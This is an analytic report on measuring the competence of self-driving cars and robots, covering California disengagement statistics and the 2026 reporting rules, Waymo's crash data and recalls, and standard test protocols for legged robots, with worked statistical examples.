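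Companies logged more than 9 million test miles in California in the last full reporting year, December 2024 to November 2025 (California Department of Motor Vehicles, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles*, 2026). About 4.2 million of those miles had no driver aboard. The year before, the total was 4.5 million miles, about 553,000 of them driverless (California DMV, *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders*, 2025).

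The department warns each year that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies." The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Report a Record 9 Million Test Miles*, about the 2022–2023 reports, also cautions against broad conclusions about what the technology can do. People compare the companies anyway. Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, a press release from an advocacy group, gives these figures for the latest year:

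| Company | Miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

The table probably covers only tests with a safety driver, because the three companies' miles add up to 4.7 million, close to the 9 million miles minus the driverless ones.

Zoox's disengagement rate is about a third of Waymo's, and chance is an unlikely explanation. If disengagements are independent, Zoox's 20 are compatible with a true rate between one per 39,000 miles and one per 99,000, while Waymo's 174 put its rate between one per 17,000 and one per 22,000. Zoox may have better cars, easier routes or test drivers who are slower to step in. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that disengagement rates in general reflect each developer's choice of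 vehicles, routes and testing strategies as well as the driving system.

### How the rate can improve while the car stays the same

Suppose a car has one disengagement per 20,000 miles on easy roads and one per 1,000 on hard ones. If a share e of its miles are easy, then

disengagements per mile = e/20,000 + (1 − e)/1,000.

When the car drives half its miles on each kind of road, it averages one disengagement per 1,900 miles. If the company shifts its testing so that 90% of the miles are on easy roads (e = 0.9), the average becomes one per 6,900 miles, even though the car is the same.

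| | Easy roads | Hard roads | Share of easy miles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tests | 1 per 20,000 | 1 per 1,000 | 50% | 1 per 1,900 |
| Same car, easier routes | 1 per 20,000 | 1 per 1,000 | 90% | 1 per 6,900 |
| Better car, harder routes | 1 per 40,000 | 1 per 2,000 | 50% | 1 per 3,800 |

The published figure can also fall even though the car has improved. If the company then improves the car so that it disengages half as often on every road, but goes back to testing on hard roads half the time, the figure drops from 6,900 miles per disengagement to 3,800.

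Real trends are open to the same doubt. Nuro's miles per disengagement fell from 2,044 in 2024 to 646 in 2025, possibly because of worse driving, harder routes or more cautious safety drivers. Waymo's rose from 5,600 to 11,000 in one year, according to Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019), but had only reached 19,234 seven years later, when the company was providing more than a million passenger trips a month in California. Growth may have slowed because Waymo now uses safety drivers mainly where its cars are not yet ready to drive alone, but this cannot be checked from the reports because they do not break down mileage by location.

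*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that disengagements may become rarer as test drivers come to trust a car, even if its software stays the same. Suppose drivers initiate 86 of every 100 disengagements. If they then step in half as often, the total falls to 57, which looks like a 43% improvement.

### What researchers found in the reports

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) found that human drivers initiated an average of 86% of the disengagements in the 2022 and 2023 reports, sometimes only as a precaution. The number of disengagements therefore depends on the drivers' judgment as well as the car's performance.

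Researchers have had more trouble establishing causes, because companies reuse the same sentences. Ward (2024), in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, found only 312 different descriptions among the 6,584 disengagements reported for 2023. Ward used software to group the descriptions by wording, then interpreted the groups by hand. In the largest group, 1,926 disengagements (29% of the year's total) came from incorrect predictions that led to a poor choice of movement. This suggests that prediction is a major weakness, but each company has its own template for descriptions, so the number may partly reflect one company's stock phrase. Ward also reports that other researchers tried to turn the reports up to 2022 into virtual test scenes, but many entries had too little detail to reconstruct what had happened.

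The state did not require standard terms for causes either (*Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences*, 2021), so researchers made up their own. Alongside perception, planning and control problems, *Trends in Autonomous Vehicle Performance* has a category called "operator takeover", which tells readers who acted but not what went wrong.

Ward cites a study of the reports up to November 2018 which found that automated systems were less likely to disengage on streets than on freeways. This may be because test drivers on busy streets take over before the system disengages. The finding does not show that city driving is easier for these cars, because the rule required the road type of each disengagement but not of each mile, so a rate per freeway mile cannot be calculated from the reports alone.

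According to another study Ward summarizes, disengagements initiated by the cars became rarer in the reports up to 2019 as companies gained experience, but drivers still took over frequently. A certifier who looked only at the automatic disengagements would have seen steady progress. However, a car cannot disengage in response to a danger it has not detected, so the drivers' takeovers are more important evidence about how the car handles unfamiliar situations.

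Few disengagements end in a crash. One study that Ward cites counted one accident for every 178 disengagements up to January 2017. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* examined 41 disengagements involved in crashes and attributed none of them to a fault in the car's perception, hardware or software. It also found that companies had mentioned some disengagements in their crash reports but left them out of their disengagement reports, so the count missed even some disengagements that involved crashes.

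### Objections to the count, and its defense

Companies had considerable discretion over what to count. If a test driver takes over when a cyclist wobbles, nobody can be sure whether the car would have coped. Robohub called disengagements "a messy statistic" because different teams report different things. The text of California's old rule covered only failures and takeovers needed for safety, but the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the 2026 rules, describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. A company that followed the narrower reading would have reported fewer disengagements for the same driving.

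Publishing the rate also created bad incentives. In the route-mix example, a hard mile adds as many disengagements as 20 easy ones, so a company could improve its rate by avoiding the roads where it had most to learn. It could also benefit if drivers delayed taking over. The company might have to report an early takeover, but if the driver waited and nothing happened, there was nothing to report. The analyses above do not show that companies chose routes or instructed drivers with this in mind, but publicity like Consumer Watchdog's headline about Nuro would tempt them to.

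The best defense of the reports was that the American public had no other standardized measure of the technology. Claims Journal (2020) reported this at a time when companies were already questioning the data's value. The defense weakened in 2021, when the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, began collecting crash reports from self-driving companies. Takeovers still have an advantage over crashes as evidence, because they are far more common and can reveal a weakness before anyone is hurt.

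### What fuller logs could show

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* suggests that a company's own logs could identify causes that the public data do not. The same logs could help to separate scripted from general competence, because they record where each car has been. A certifier could take a set of streets and calculate

effect of familiarity = disengagements per mile on first visits − disengagements per mile on later visits.

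Suppose a fleet has 50 disengagements in 100,000 miles on streets new to it, and 45 in 900,000 miles on streets it has driven before. It averages about one disengagement per 10,500 miles overall, but one per 2,000 on new streets and one per 20,000 on familiar ones. A company expanding into a new city should expect a rate closer to the one on new streets, at least at first.

Comparing visits to the same streets keeps the roads constant, but the company may have updated the software between visits, so the log needs to include the version. Test drivers may also be more nervous on a street they don't know and take over sooner. Measures that don't depend on the driver, such as how close the car came to a pedestrian, would help check for this. If the company mapped a street in detail or trained on recordings from it, the first test drive there should not count as a first visit.

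Engineers can also use the log to simulate what would have happened if the driver had not taken over. This could separate necessary takeovers from precautionary ones, provided the simulator reproduces how the car and the people around it would have behaved. Separate disengagement rates for each road type, type of weather and time of day would solve the route-mix problem, because the certifier could weight them by the conditions expected in use instead of those the company chose for its tests.

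### The rules of April 2026

California's new regulations, approved on 28 April 2026, replace disengagement reports with several narrower measures. The California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires companies to report:

- **System failures.** Companies report each time a test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably. They give the time, the coordinates and a cause from a standard list, and may not leave out a failure because a simulation predicts that it would have been harmless.
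- **Immobilizations.** These are cases in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue without a person driving or retrieving it. Companies also report how long it stood there and whether it blocked emergency vehicles.
- **Hard braking.** An event counts if the automated system slows the car by at least 3 m/s (about 7 mph), braking at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more.
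- **Miles driven.** Companies give a monthly total for each test car, divided into miles with and without a driver.

Companies must also send the state their federal crash reports and any police notices of traffic violations. According to the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), monthly reporting began on 26 August 2026, and the first quarterly reports were due by 30 September. Commercial driverless fleets now have to report immobilizations and miles, which partly closes the largest gap in the old system. State officials previously learned of stranded cars only from social media and the news, according to the California State Assembly paper.

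The regulations also set minimum mileages for each stage, listed in the testing rules and in the California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*:

| Vehicle | With a safety driver, before driverless testing | Without a driver, before commercial driverless service | Before expanding the permitted conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,001 pounds | 50,000 | 50,000 more | 25,000 |
| Heavier trucks | 500,000 | 500,000 more | 250,000 |
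| Low-speed vehicles | 10,000 | 10,000 more | 10,000 |

The law firm blog Inside Global Tech calculates that an ordinary robotaxi needs at least 100,000 test miles before it can carry paying passengers without a driver. Truck companies may drive up to 400,000 of each 500,000 test miles in other states.

These distances are too short to rule out rare failures. If a car drives 50,000 miles without a given kind of event, the 3/n rule supports a rate of no more than about one per 17,000 miles. A test of that length could reveal frequent failures, but RAND calculated that a car would have to drive 3.9 million miles without a reported injury to show that it matches the human rate. The mileage requirement also sets no maximum number of failures, so the department has to judge whether the results are good enough.

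Companies must also submit a safety case demonstrating that the vehicle's hardware, software and operations are safe, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The department may have outside experts review it, and can therefore ask for the evidence on unfamiliar conditions that the public reports lack. But companies submit a description of their evidence rather than all of it. The department also dropped a proposal to require a revised safety case within ten business days of any material change, which is a significant concession because each software update can change how the vehicle behaves.

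### Familiar and unfamiliar roads under the new rules

The expansion requirement comes closest to a test of general competence. A company that wants to test driverless cars in a new area, on a new type of road or at different hours must first drive 25,000 miles in those conditions with a safety driver. This provides evidence from the new conditions before the company removes the driver. But the company can keep adjusting the software during those miles, so this is not a held-out test. By the end, the software may be as well tuned to the new streets as to the old ones.

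Companies must drive the required miles "throughout the operational design domain," but the mileage rule sets no minimum for each type of road. The car in the route-mix example would have about three disengagements if it drove 49,000 of its 50,000 miles on easy roads, and about 26 if it split the miles evenly.

The new definition of a failure may also exclude the mistakes that matter most here. The department says the old count "did not provide meaningful safety insights" and the new one captures actual performance problems instead of conservative driving. But a car can misjudge an unfamiliar scene while all its parts work as designed, just as the warehouse robot that stops only for yellow vests is not malfunctioning when it drives toward someone in a dark coat. A company could reasonably read the rule as excluding such an error, even if the test driver had to prevent a collision. Incorrect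 predictions, the largest specific cause in Ward's analysis, might then disappear from the public record.

Hard braking is a more objective measure because it depends on fixed thresholds rather than a driver's or company's opinion. Companies must also report what object the system detected, or that it recognized none, which could expose needless stops. But a car that fails to notice a pedestrian does not brake, so a low count can come from smooth driving or from missed dangers. The 35 mph threshold also excludes slower city streets, where cars encounter many pedestrians.

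Analysts can now use the coordinates of each failure to see whether failures cluster in a newly opened neighborhood, whereas the old reports gave only the type of road. But the reports still don't include the number of miles driven there. Suppose a company reports ten failures in a new neighborhood and ten in its old ones. If it drove 5,000 miles in the new neighborhood and 95,000 in the old ones, the failure rate was 19 times as high in the new one. If it drove 50,000 miles in the new neighborhood and 50,000 in the old ones, the rates were the same. The monthly mileage reports would look the same in both cases.

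The new measures therefore show where some failures happen, but not whether cars fail more often in unfamiliar conditions. The state could fix much of this by asking companies to report each car's monthly miles separately for streets the fleet has and hasn't driven before, and to classify each failure the same way. Companies already record where their cars go, so this would add little more than a column to each report.

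## Crashes and recalls when driverless cars meet new conditions

Once a robotaxi company removes its safety drivers, the main public evidence about its cars is crashes, recalls and federal investigations. Some of this evidence bears directly on general competence, because when a company enters a new city or lets its cars onto freeways, the cars encounter streets, weather and events that their earlier record did not contain. This is a natural experiment, a comparison that arises without an experimenter setting it up. It is weaker than a held-out test because the company chooses the city and prepares its cars for it.

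### Injury crashes in five cities

The latest comparison with human drivers comes from Waymo itself and covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, through June 2026. Waymo counts crashes in which anyone reported an injury, whoever was at fault, using the crash reports it must file with NHTSA. The benchmark is the crash rate of human drivers in the same areas, excluding freeways and weighted toward the neighborhoods where Waymo's cars drive most.

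| | Miles (millions) | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 62–78% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 87–93% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 55–74% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 71–92% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% | 74–95% |
| All five | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |

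Waymo's cars had 183 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,024. They had three crashes with serious or fatal injuries, where human drivers would have had about 58, a reduction of 95% (range 85% to 99%). This range is calculated from the number of crashes, assuming that crashes are independent and the human rate is exact. Deaths are still too rare to compare separately.

The percentage reduction is much larger in San Francisco than in Los Angeles mainly because human drivers crash so much more often in San Francisco, so the percentages are a poor guide to where the cars drive best. Waymo's rate varies far less between cities (0.52 to 0.86) than the human rate (1.95 to 6.71). This is good evidence of general competence on ordinary streets in these cities, because a system that had merely memorized Phoenix would probably do much worse elsewhere. But Waymo prepares for each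 city before it opens there, and the figures don't measure how the cars would do without that preparation.

### Results in newly opened areas

Atlanta is the newest city in the table. An earlier edition of Waymo's analysis left out the comparison for Atlanta because the cars had driven too few miles there. Waymo (2026) first included it in June, using data through March. The delay makes statistical sense, but it leaves a new city without a published comparison during the months when its conditions are least familiar.

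Waymo's totals are cumulative, so readers can subtract one edition from the next to find the crashes in between. The figures through March imply five injury crashes in Atlanta's first 5.4 million miles, and the figures through June imply two more in the next 3.2 million. The rate fell from 0.93 to 0.62 per million miles, but with so few crashes this could easily be chance. The seven crashes are compatible with a true rate anywhere between 0.33 and 1.67 per million miles. The evidence is weaker still for the claim that serious crashes in Atlanta are down 100%. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 serious crashes over the same distance, and a fleet that was no safer would have none about 15% of the time.

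In a June statement quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026), Waymo stressed that its results had stayed consistent as it expanded into Atlanta and began serving airports. The pooled reduction in injury crashes has changed little, from 80% over the company's first 7.1 million miles, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), to 82% now. But Atlanta accounts for only 3% of the miles, so if the cars there had crashed three times as often, the overall reduction would still have been 81%. Judging whether the cars cope with a new city requires separate figures for each city.

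### Objections to the comparison

People don't report many crashes to the police, so Waymo assumes that 32% of human drivers' crashes go unreported and raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and the reduction would be smaller but still about 74%.

The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared Waymo's cars with human-driven cars over 25.3 million miles in four cities. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* reports that Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than all human-driven cars and 90% fewer than recent models. CleanTechnica suggests that Waymo would look less impressive next to new cars with modern driver assistance, but in this comparison the

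 difference was small.

Other gaps in Waymo's crash data are harder to fill. Waymo notes that its benchmark does not adjust for time of day and that its cities have no appreciable snowfall, so the data don't show how the cars perform in snow. The analysis also pools every software version. Waymo correctly explains that splitting the miles by version would make the results less certain, but averaging across versions could hide a dangerous update. The company does not treat low crash rates as proof that its cars are safe enough, and relies on its safety case for that.

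Crash counts also omit harm that involves no collision. The Verge Today describes a Waymo car that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026. Such delays rarely appear in the federal crash reports.

Comparable figures for other operators are scarce. They must report crashes to NHTSA too, but calculating a crash rate also requires detailed mileage data. David Zuby, the chief research officer of the insurers' safety institute IIHS, praised Waymo for publishing both crash and mileage data and hoped that other companies would follow. Researchers have compared driverless cars from Waymo and its former competitor Cruise within San Francisco, but not across several cities as Waymo does for its own fleet. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* instead compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage. That method can show that intersection crashes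 make up a relatively small share of a fleet's crashes, but not whether the fleet crashes less often overall.

### School buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. In August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how its cars predict what other vehicles will do. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, cars running this software sometimes drove on after stopping for a school bus, while children might still be crossing. The software had calculated that the car was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and it treated moving out of the way as more important than staying stopped.

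Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. After a media report of an incident in Atlanta on that date, NHTSA opened an investigation in October. Waymo updated all affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

The violations continued after the update. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that Austin's school district had documented 19 by the time of the recall, including five after a letter from Waymo assuring the district that updates were in place. By late January, bus cameras had recorded 23, according to Education Week (2026).

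One of the later cases had a different immediate cause, an error by a remote assistant. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car that stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January. The car prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No," and the car drove past. Software that waits longer would not prevent this error. Human drivers also set a low standard here, since five other vehicles passed the same bus.

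In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo completed the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The problem therefore persisted, but the update may still have reduced it. Cars ran the faulty software widely for about nine weeks, whereas nearly a year passed between the update and the new investigation, and the fleet was growing. If, for example, 40 of 100 incidents came in the first period and 60 in the second, the weekly number would have fallen from about 4.4 to 1.2. Waymo says that it has received no citations since March, according to the website Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

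Waymo traced the original fault to an update it had sent to its whole fleet, so the failure can't simply be attributed to unfamiliarity with Austin and Atlanta, both fairly new markets. If cars in Phoenix passed stopped buses just as often, the software was the cause, but if they did so less often, local conditions probably contributed. Raw incident counts can't show which is true, because Austin's bus cameras may record violations that go unnoticed elsewhere.

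### Freeway construction zones

Waymo began carrying the public on freeways in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025, according to Fox News. Freeways were new to the service, and the cars had trouble when construction crews closed sections of them. The table draws on NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) and, for the second recall, on *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

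| 2026 | What the cars did | What Waymo changed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Drove past ramp-closure signs into planned work zones in Phoenix, six times | Restricted freeway driving, then improved its information about closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving, updated the software from 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June |
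| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents in closed lanes | Updated the software on 6 November to reduce exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three cars entered lanes closed off with cones | Stopped freeway trips nationwide and filed a recall of 4,488 vehicles |

Waymo attributed the May incidents to software that failed to recognize the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The June update addressed both causes and made cars slow down when they might be in such a zone, but cars entered construction zones again in the autumn. California barred the cars from its freeways in November, and a spokesperson for the state's motor vehicle department said the repeated incursions made them an "imminent hazard to public safety." Waymo reports no collisions or injuries in the autumn incidents.

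Fifteen of the 24 incidents happened on three days. When one human driver misreads a row of cones, the next may still get it right, but cars with the same software are likely to repeat the mistake. The incidents therefore count as fewer than 24 independent failures, just as trials in the same warehouse are not fully independent tests. Because the cars share software, a weakness that looks minor in one car can also endanger a road crew several times in one night.

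These incidents show that the cars' ability to handle lane closures did not extend reliably to the freeways where they were operating. Readers can't tell how often it failed unless Waymo publishes how many closures its cars met and how many they handled correctly.

### Floods, a blackout and police hand signals

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the flood swept the car away in San Antonio, but nobody was hurt. The perception system had detected the hazard, but the car responded to it wrongly.

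Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, it used weather controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads that might flood. This restriction can be effective if the forecasts and maps are right, but it did not make the cars better at handling water, and it offers no protection from a burst water main on a dry day. NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall listed the final remedy as still under development.

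During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo had to take its cars off the road because they could not operate properly without working traffic signals, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. Withdrawing a fleet may keep its passengers safe, but a car that stops in an intersection during a blackout can still delay a fire engine.

In November 2026, on the same day as the second freeway recall, Waymo filed another recall because its cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. An officer directing traffic often has to overrule a green light. A test in which the officer and the traffic light always agree cannot show which one a car obeys.

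### What averages and single failures can show

None of these failures visibly affects the crash table. Waymo reported no collisions in the school bus recall or the autumn freeway incidents, the benchmark excludes freeways, and San Antonio is not one of the five cities.

A much more consistent failure could also stay hidden. Suppose a car meets a certain situation once in 100,000 miles, handles it wrongly every time, and injures someone one time in 1,000. Over 271.3 million miles, the fleet would fail about 2,700 times and cause about three injury crashes. The total would rise from 183 to 186, and the reduction would still round to 82%. If Waymo then moved to a city where the situation was 100 times as common, the same weakness would cause about one injury crash per million miles, which is more than its current rate of injury crashes from all causes.

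The school bus failures don't show that the rest of Waymo's driving is scripted, either. The cars had seven crashes that injured pedestrians, where human drivers would have had about 93, and 15 intersection crashes with injuries instead of 404. They drove on busy streets, where pedestrians' movements were not scripted. A failure is evidence about situations that share its cause. The flood recall, for example, raises doubts about what else the cars detect correctly and then drive into, but it gives little reason to doubt that they can see a cyclist.

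Competence can also vary across crash types without leading to a recall. Waymo's injury crashes between vehicles traveling in the same direction, mostly rear-end collisions, fell by 48%, compared with 96% for injury crashes at intersections. Waymo does not publish who was at fault, so these figures don't show how many of the remaining collisions its cars could have avoided.

### Whether a patch adds general competence

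The recall reports describe three kinds of repair. Keeping cars off flooded roads reduces the competence they need without adding any. Giving cars better information about planned closures helps only with closures that someone has reported in advance, so that part of the freeway remedy is close to scripted competence. Improving how cars recognize construction zones could help at sites that nobody has listed. The autumn incidents show that this improvement didn't help enough, though it may have prevented other incidents.

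The school bus patch is harder to classify as scripted or general. It makes cars wait for a school bus even when the software calculates that they are in the way. This should work for any school bus in any city, so it is more general than a list of addresses in Austin. But if the software still wrongly calculates that a car is in the way, it might make the same mistake beside a fire engine or a crossing guard, where the new rule may not apply.

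A tester could find out by comparing the reported situation with new variants that share its cause. For school buses, the variants might include a bus on the far side of a wide road, one with a broken light, or a crossing guard with a stop sign. Then

breadth of the patch = fall in failure rate on new variants / fall in failure rate on the reported situation.

Suppose that before a patch, cars failed in 40% of tests on both the reported scenes and their variants. After the patch, they fail in 2% of the reported scenes but 30% of the variants. The failure rate fell by 38 points on the reported scenes and 10 on the variants, so the breadth is 10/38, or about 0.26. The patch has mostly added one more case that the cars can handle. A value near 1 would suggest general competence across the variants tested. The developers should not see the variants before the patch is final. The tester should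 also repeat older tests, since the school bus problem began with an update meant to improve something else.

The same question can be answered with data from the road if the company reports failures per encounter, separately for each software version and city. If patched cars met 3,000 stopped school buses in newly opened cities and passed none of them illegally, the 3/n rule would put the failure rate below about one in 1,000 for buses like those. Waymo is preparing for service in more than 20 further cities, according to Fox News, so it will have many chances to collect such figures. It should not rely only on its own cars' logs, because a car that fails to recognize a school bus may not record that it met one. Austin's bus cameras avoid this problem because they film every car that passes.

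## Standard test protocols: repeatable courses and undisclosed scenarios

Crash records exist only after a company has put its cars on the road. Before that, buyers and regulators often rely on standard tests, in which all products of a kind face the same tasks under the same rules. To be fair, such a test should give a robot the same result in every laboratory. The simplest way to achieve this is to publish a fixed course with exact dimensions, but makers can then build the course and train their robots on it.

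If a laboratory keeps its test scenarios secret, manufacturers can't train their robots for them. But manufacturers also can't check that the laboratory treated them fairly, and two laboratories that invent their own scenarios may disagree about the same robot.

A simple calculation shows how much secrecy can matter. Let g be the share of submitted robots that have general competence for the conditions the test should cover, and suppose the rest have only scripted competence. If the two groups pass with probabilities P₁ and P₂, then

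share of passing robots with general competence = g × P₁ / (g × P₁ + (1 − g) × P₂).

Suppose half of the robots tested have general competence (g = 50%) and 95% of those pass either kind of test (P₁ = 95%). Robots with scripted competence might pass a published course 90% of the time, in which case 51% of the robots that pass have general competence, barely more than before the test. If robots with scripted competence pass only 20% of the time on undisclosed scenes, that share rises to 83%.

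### Published tests for walking robots

ISO 18646-5, an international standard for testing how legged robots move, became final on 24 July 2026. ISO (2026) says it provides methods for specifying and evaluating locomotion performance, for example when a customer accepts a delivery. According to its scope, it "is not intended for the verification or validation of safety requirements." A maker could therefore truthfully advertise good test results for a robot that is dangerous to stand beside. A separate project, ISO 25785-1, covers safety requirements for robots that balance actively.

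The final draft covered two-legged, four-legged and multi-legged robots but, according to ISO, did not specify which kinds of performance to test for each type. If makers can choose, a buyer needs to know which tests they left out, because a robot with excellent results for speed and slopes may have done badly on a test that its maker did not report.

In April 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which designed the tests for the DARPA Robotics Challenge, proposed a small set of walking and handling tasks as the minimum a commercial humanoid should be able to do. Most of the tasks in its *Humanoid Robot Baseline Performance Benchmark* come from existing NIST tests, and some require the robot to work in confined spaces or make simple decisions.

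NIST plans to publish the apparatus designs and 3D models so that developers can also use them for "robot training and control development." Makers can have their robots tested at NIST or another facility, or receive the apparatus and run the tests themselves. NIST will then pool the results to show the state of the art.

The benchmark could help the industry, because there is currently "no agreed-upon way to measure what any of them can actually do," as Aaron Prather of the standards body ASTM International says of humanoid robots in The Robot Report's *NIST proposes a baseline performance benchmark for humanoid robots* (2026). But a good score would be weak evidence for a certifier, because the maker may have trained the robot on an exact virtual copy of the course and then run the test itself, perhaps many times. A bad score would be more informative, because a robot that fails basic tasks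 its maker could practice is unlikely to cope with harder ones the maker couldn't practice. In late May, NIST was still seeking participants and agreement on the tasks.

ASTM's draft test for legged robots is closer to a safety question because it concerns whether the robots stay upright when disturbed. Its technical contact is Bowen Weng, who led the impactor tests on Digit. ASTM International's *New Test Methods for Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robots* (2023) gives a start date of 22 June 2023, and the entry still showed no ballot in February 2026. The responsible subcommittee had no active standards in September 2025, according to ASTM International's *Subcommittee F45.06 on Legged Robot Systems*.

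A standard for such blows could specify the striking machine, the measurements and the range of speeds and directions without listing the individual blows. The laboratory could then draw each blow at random from that range. The laboratory should also vary when in the robot's step the blow lands, since a maker could otherwise tune the controller to one moment.

China has the most ambitious plan. Its industry ministry's draft guideline proposes at least 100 key standards for humanoids by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). The standards would cover capability testing, safety governance and methods for grading robots. The draft, which was open for public comment until 23 September 2026, also proposes requirements for how well humanoids adapt to factory environments. A grade for adaptability could be good evidence of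 general competence if it specifies the range of floors, lighting and layouts it covers and testers draw conditions from that range. But if testers use only one model factory, a robot can earn the grade with scripted competence.

Deployment may come before the standards. Xinhua reports that a government program launched in June aims to have humanoids in regular use in representative settings by the end of 2026, and to be able to deploy them on a scale of 10,000 units.

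### Different results from the same test

A published course lets every laboratory run the same test, but it does not guarantee the same result. Weng and colleagues had robots move repeatedly to the same position, using a procedure adapted from ISO 9283, a 1990 standard for industrial robots. They found steady positioning errors for a factory arm but varying ones for a humanoid, the Unitree G1. The spread of the G1's errors also changed from run to run.

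In the talk *Robotics Standards and Performance Measurement*, Norton (2025), who chairs ASTM's robotics committee, concludes that the ISO procedure does not give repeatable results for humanoids. Two robots are too few to support such a general conclusion. The arm ran commercial software while the G1 ran a custom controller, so another controller might have given steadier results. But there is reason to expect the same problem in other humanoids. The usual calculations assume that errors are independent and follow the same distribution in every repetition, and Weng and colleagues note that real robots often drift as they repeat a movement.

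Results can also differ between laboratories. Norton describes RB2, an experiment in which two laboratories ran five learning methods on pouring, scooping, insertion and zipping tasks. Performance varied by about 20%, even though the laboratories tried to run the tests identically. The RB2 paper concludes that "absolute performance numbers on a benchmark task are meaningless" and proposes that each laboratory compare new methods only with baselines it has run itself.

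Comparisons within one laboratory are enough to rank methods, but not for a certifier who needs the failure rate itself. One option is to send the same reference robot to every laboratory. If it falls twice as often in one as in another, the certifier knows the courses differ in some way the published dimensions do not capture.

For humanoids, a fixed course can therefore give up secrecy without achieving the repeatability that justified publishing it.

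### Rounding results so that laboratories agree

Weng and colleagues propose a way to make the reported result repeatable even though individual trials vary. Before testing starts, the organizers divide the scale of possible results into intervals of equal width. Each laboratory then runs trials until its estimate of a measure such as the robot's fall rate has a small enough margin of error, and reports the midpoint of the interval that contains the estimate.

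Suppose the intervals are two percentage points wide and one of them runs from 4% to 6%. If one laboratory measures a fall rate of 4.7% and another measures 5.2%, both report 5%. Rounding makes the result less precise. If the original estimate is within γ of the true value, and the intervals have width α, the reported value is within

γ + α/2.

Wider intervals make agreement more likely but the result less informative. Weng and colleagues illustrate this with a test that always returns the middle of the scale, whatever the robot does, so its results are perfectly repeatable but worthless.

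Rounding also fails near the boundaries. If the true fall rate is 6%, one laboratory may measure 5.9% and report 5%, while another measures 6.1% and reports 7%. An earlier method described by Capito and colleagues reduces this risk by choosing the position of the first boundary at random. All laboratories must then use the same boundaries. If two estimates differ by D, the chance that they fall in different intervals is

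D/α, for D no larger than α.

Agreement can therefore require many trials. Suppose the true fall rate is 5% and the organizers want two laboratories to report the same value 95% of the time. Each laboratory needs about 2,400 independent trials if the intervals are 10 percentage points wide, and about 60,000 if they are 2 points wide. Running that many trials is practical in a simulator, but not with a humanoid that someone has to pick up after each fall.

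Weng and colleagues' own formula gives more optimistic results. With c for the chance that an estimate misses its margin γ, and β for the permitted chance that two laboratories disagree, it sets the width at

α = 2γ × (1 − √(1 − (1 − β)/(1 − c)²)).

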